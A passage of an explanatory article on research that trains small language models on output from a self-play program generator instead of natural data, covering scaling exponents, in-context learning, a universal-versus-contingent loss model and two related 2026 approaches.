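The loss approaches the floor $E$ as compute grows, and $b$ determines how fast. With $b=0.123$, the value for web text, ten times as much compute reduces the gap between the loss and $E$ by about 25 percent. The next table compares the fitted exponents with published ones for models trained directly on the same kind of data.

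| Data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Pictures | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The paper's main result is that the loss fell predictably on all of these. The exponents are less certain. Storing the same pictures with the colour values in a different order changed the exponent from 0.145 to 0.066, although the researchers report no appreciable difference in how well the models predicted the pictures.

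Similar exponents also don't mean similarly accurate predictions, because each curve levels off at its own loss. The million-parameter learner needed 5.34 bits per byte for web text, more than the roughly 4.5 to 5 needed by a fixed table of English letter frequencies, though such a table has to be built from English text.

The training itself used no natural data, but the researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose the learning rates, the batch size and the penalty strength $\beta$.

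### Is the generator necessary?

The researchers compared self-play with two fixed sources of training data. The first was random programs in the same language, with the same ten shortcuts. The loss fell much more slowly with these, so access to every possible program isn't enough. The second was random grammars, which are sets of rules that repeatedly replace symbols with strings of other symbols, producing nested, repetitive sequences. Models trained on these sequences did better than self-play models on text and code, which have a similar structure, but much worse on pictures, music, audio and speech.

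To check that the generator itself improved, the researchers collected programs from different stages of its training and trained a new learner on the same amount of data from each collection. Learners trained on collections that included later programs had lower loss on text, audio and pictures. These collections also had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Liu and colleagues applied to code problems.

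By round 256, the generator had written programs that output geometric sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27. By round 512, it had also written one that outputs the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), where each number is the sum of the previous two, minus 256 when the sum is too large for a byte. Random typing produced neither kind of sequence in 164 million programs.

From this, the researchers estimate how long random typing would take. If a program of a given kind has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is about $e^{-pn}$, which is 5 percent when $pn=3$. With 164 million attempts, $p$ is probably below 1.8 in 100 million. At 1,024 new programs per round, the first such program would be expected after round 53,000. This is a lower bound, and the true figure could be far higher. The comparison may also understate the generator's lead, because the researchers saved its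 programs only once every 256 rounds and could have missed earlier examples. They haven't shown that these sequences are what helps the learner predict natural data.

### Working out a rule from examples

A large language model can often infer a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Cowsik and colleagues gave their learner solved examples followed by an unsolved one. With enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed a string, looked up one item of a pair from the other, and tracked a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). It also improved at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and at adding two numbers.

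On addition, the model first guessed common bytes, then copied numbers from the examples. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it started to get the first four right too. Models trained on random programs showed little of this ability. Grammar-trained models were good at looking up pairs but weak at the other tasks.

### Universal structure and facts about the world

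Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and copying. Contingent information is specific to one world or dataset, such as how English words are spelled or which city is the capital of France. They write the loss as

$$L = E + k_1 N^{-u} + k_2 D_c^{-v} + k_3 D_u^{-w},$$

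where $N$ is the model's size, $D_c$ the amount of contingent information available to it, and $D_u$ the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Self-play increases only $D_u$. The third term stays where it is and becomes part of the floor, so no amount of self-play can supply the missing facts.

If self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate, this formula predicts the power laws in the experiments. But the researchers assumed both the formula's form and the power-law rate, and didn't measure $D_c$ or $D_u$ separately. They tentatively suggest that universal structure may also account for much of what ordinary models gain from more data.

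A model can still learn the missing facts by training on natural data afterwards. The researchers continued training a 24.4-million-parameter self-play model this way and compared it with one that started from random parameters. The self-play model reached a low loss on environmental sounds after 320 million bytes of natural data, compared with 496 million for the other model. On pictures, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The gap had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

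These savings of about 170 million bytes don't count the self-play itself, which used billions of bytes. The researchers argue that one self-play model can be the starting point for many later ones, as it was for all three kinds of data in this test. Even so, the method would be worthwhile mainly where natural data is scarce.

Bloem showed in 2025 that models trained on the output of random computations can predict real data they have never seen. Cowsik and colleagues, who acknowledge this in their paper, added a generator that learns which programs to write. Yoav Levine, who supervised their study, gives it too much of the credit when he claims in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* that it "disproved" the assumption that a model needs enormous amounts of real-world data to learn anything useful. He also calls the study a proof of concept with small models.

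### Two other ways to generate the data

Two papers from October 2026 pursue the same goal without a generator that trains alongside the learner. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) have a large language model repeatedly rewrite one data-generating program. They keep a rewrite only if a small network trained on its output does at least as well as before on a chosen task, such as predicting encyclopedia articles. Unlike self-play, this method uses natural data to judge the program, but it produces a program that people can read and reuse.

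The results support the idea of universal structure. In one test, the task was to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, but the language model saw only the scores of its programs and not the task itself. Networks trained on these programs solved 19.6 percent of the problems, compared with 21.6 percent when the language model had seen the task, though results varied widely from run to run.

But the advantage again faded with further training. The best programs led the other sources of synthetic data by 0.78 to 1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps on language or code, but by only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000 steps. Gu and colleagues also found that the advantage at a fixed amount of training shrank as the models grew, and their largest model had just 3.4 million parameters. If the same is true of self-play, its advantage could be small in models of practical size.

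In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) train their model on sequences from random networks rather than from a learned generator. Each sequence comes from a new network of 8 to 32 connected variables, some of which change at every step and others only at every second or fourth step, or less often. Like natural text, these sequences have a few very common symbols and weak links between distant ones. After reading up to a million bytes of Wikipedia in one of six languages, with its parameters fixed, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits to encode each further byte. Its information about each language came from the text it had just read.

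These figures are much lower than those from self-play, but the model had about 300 million parameters and could use roughly 250 times as much preceding text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings of their random networks by how well the trained model predicted natural language. Cowsik and colleagues showed that self-play scales better than random programs, but a well-designed fixed source might still match it. Testing this would require training models of the same size, with the same context length and compute, on both kinds of data.
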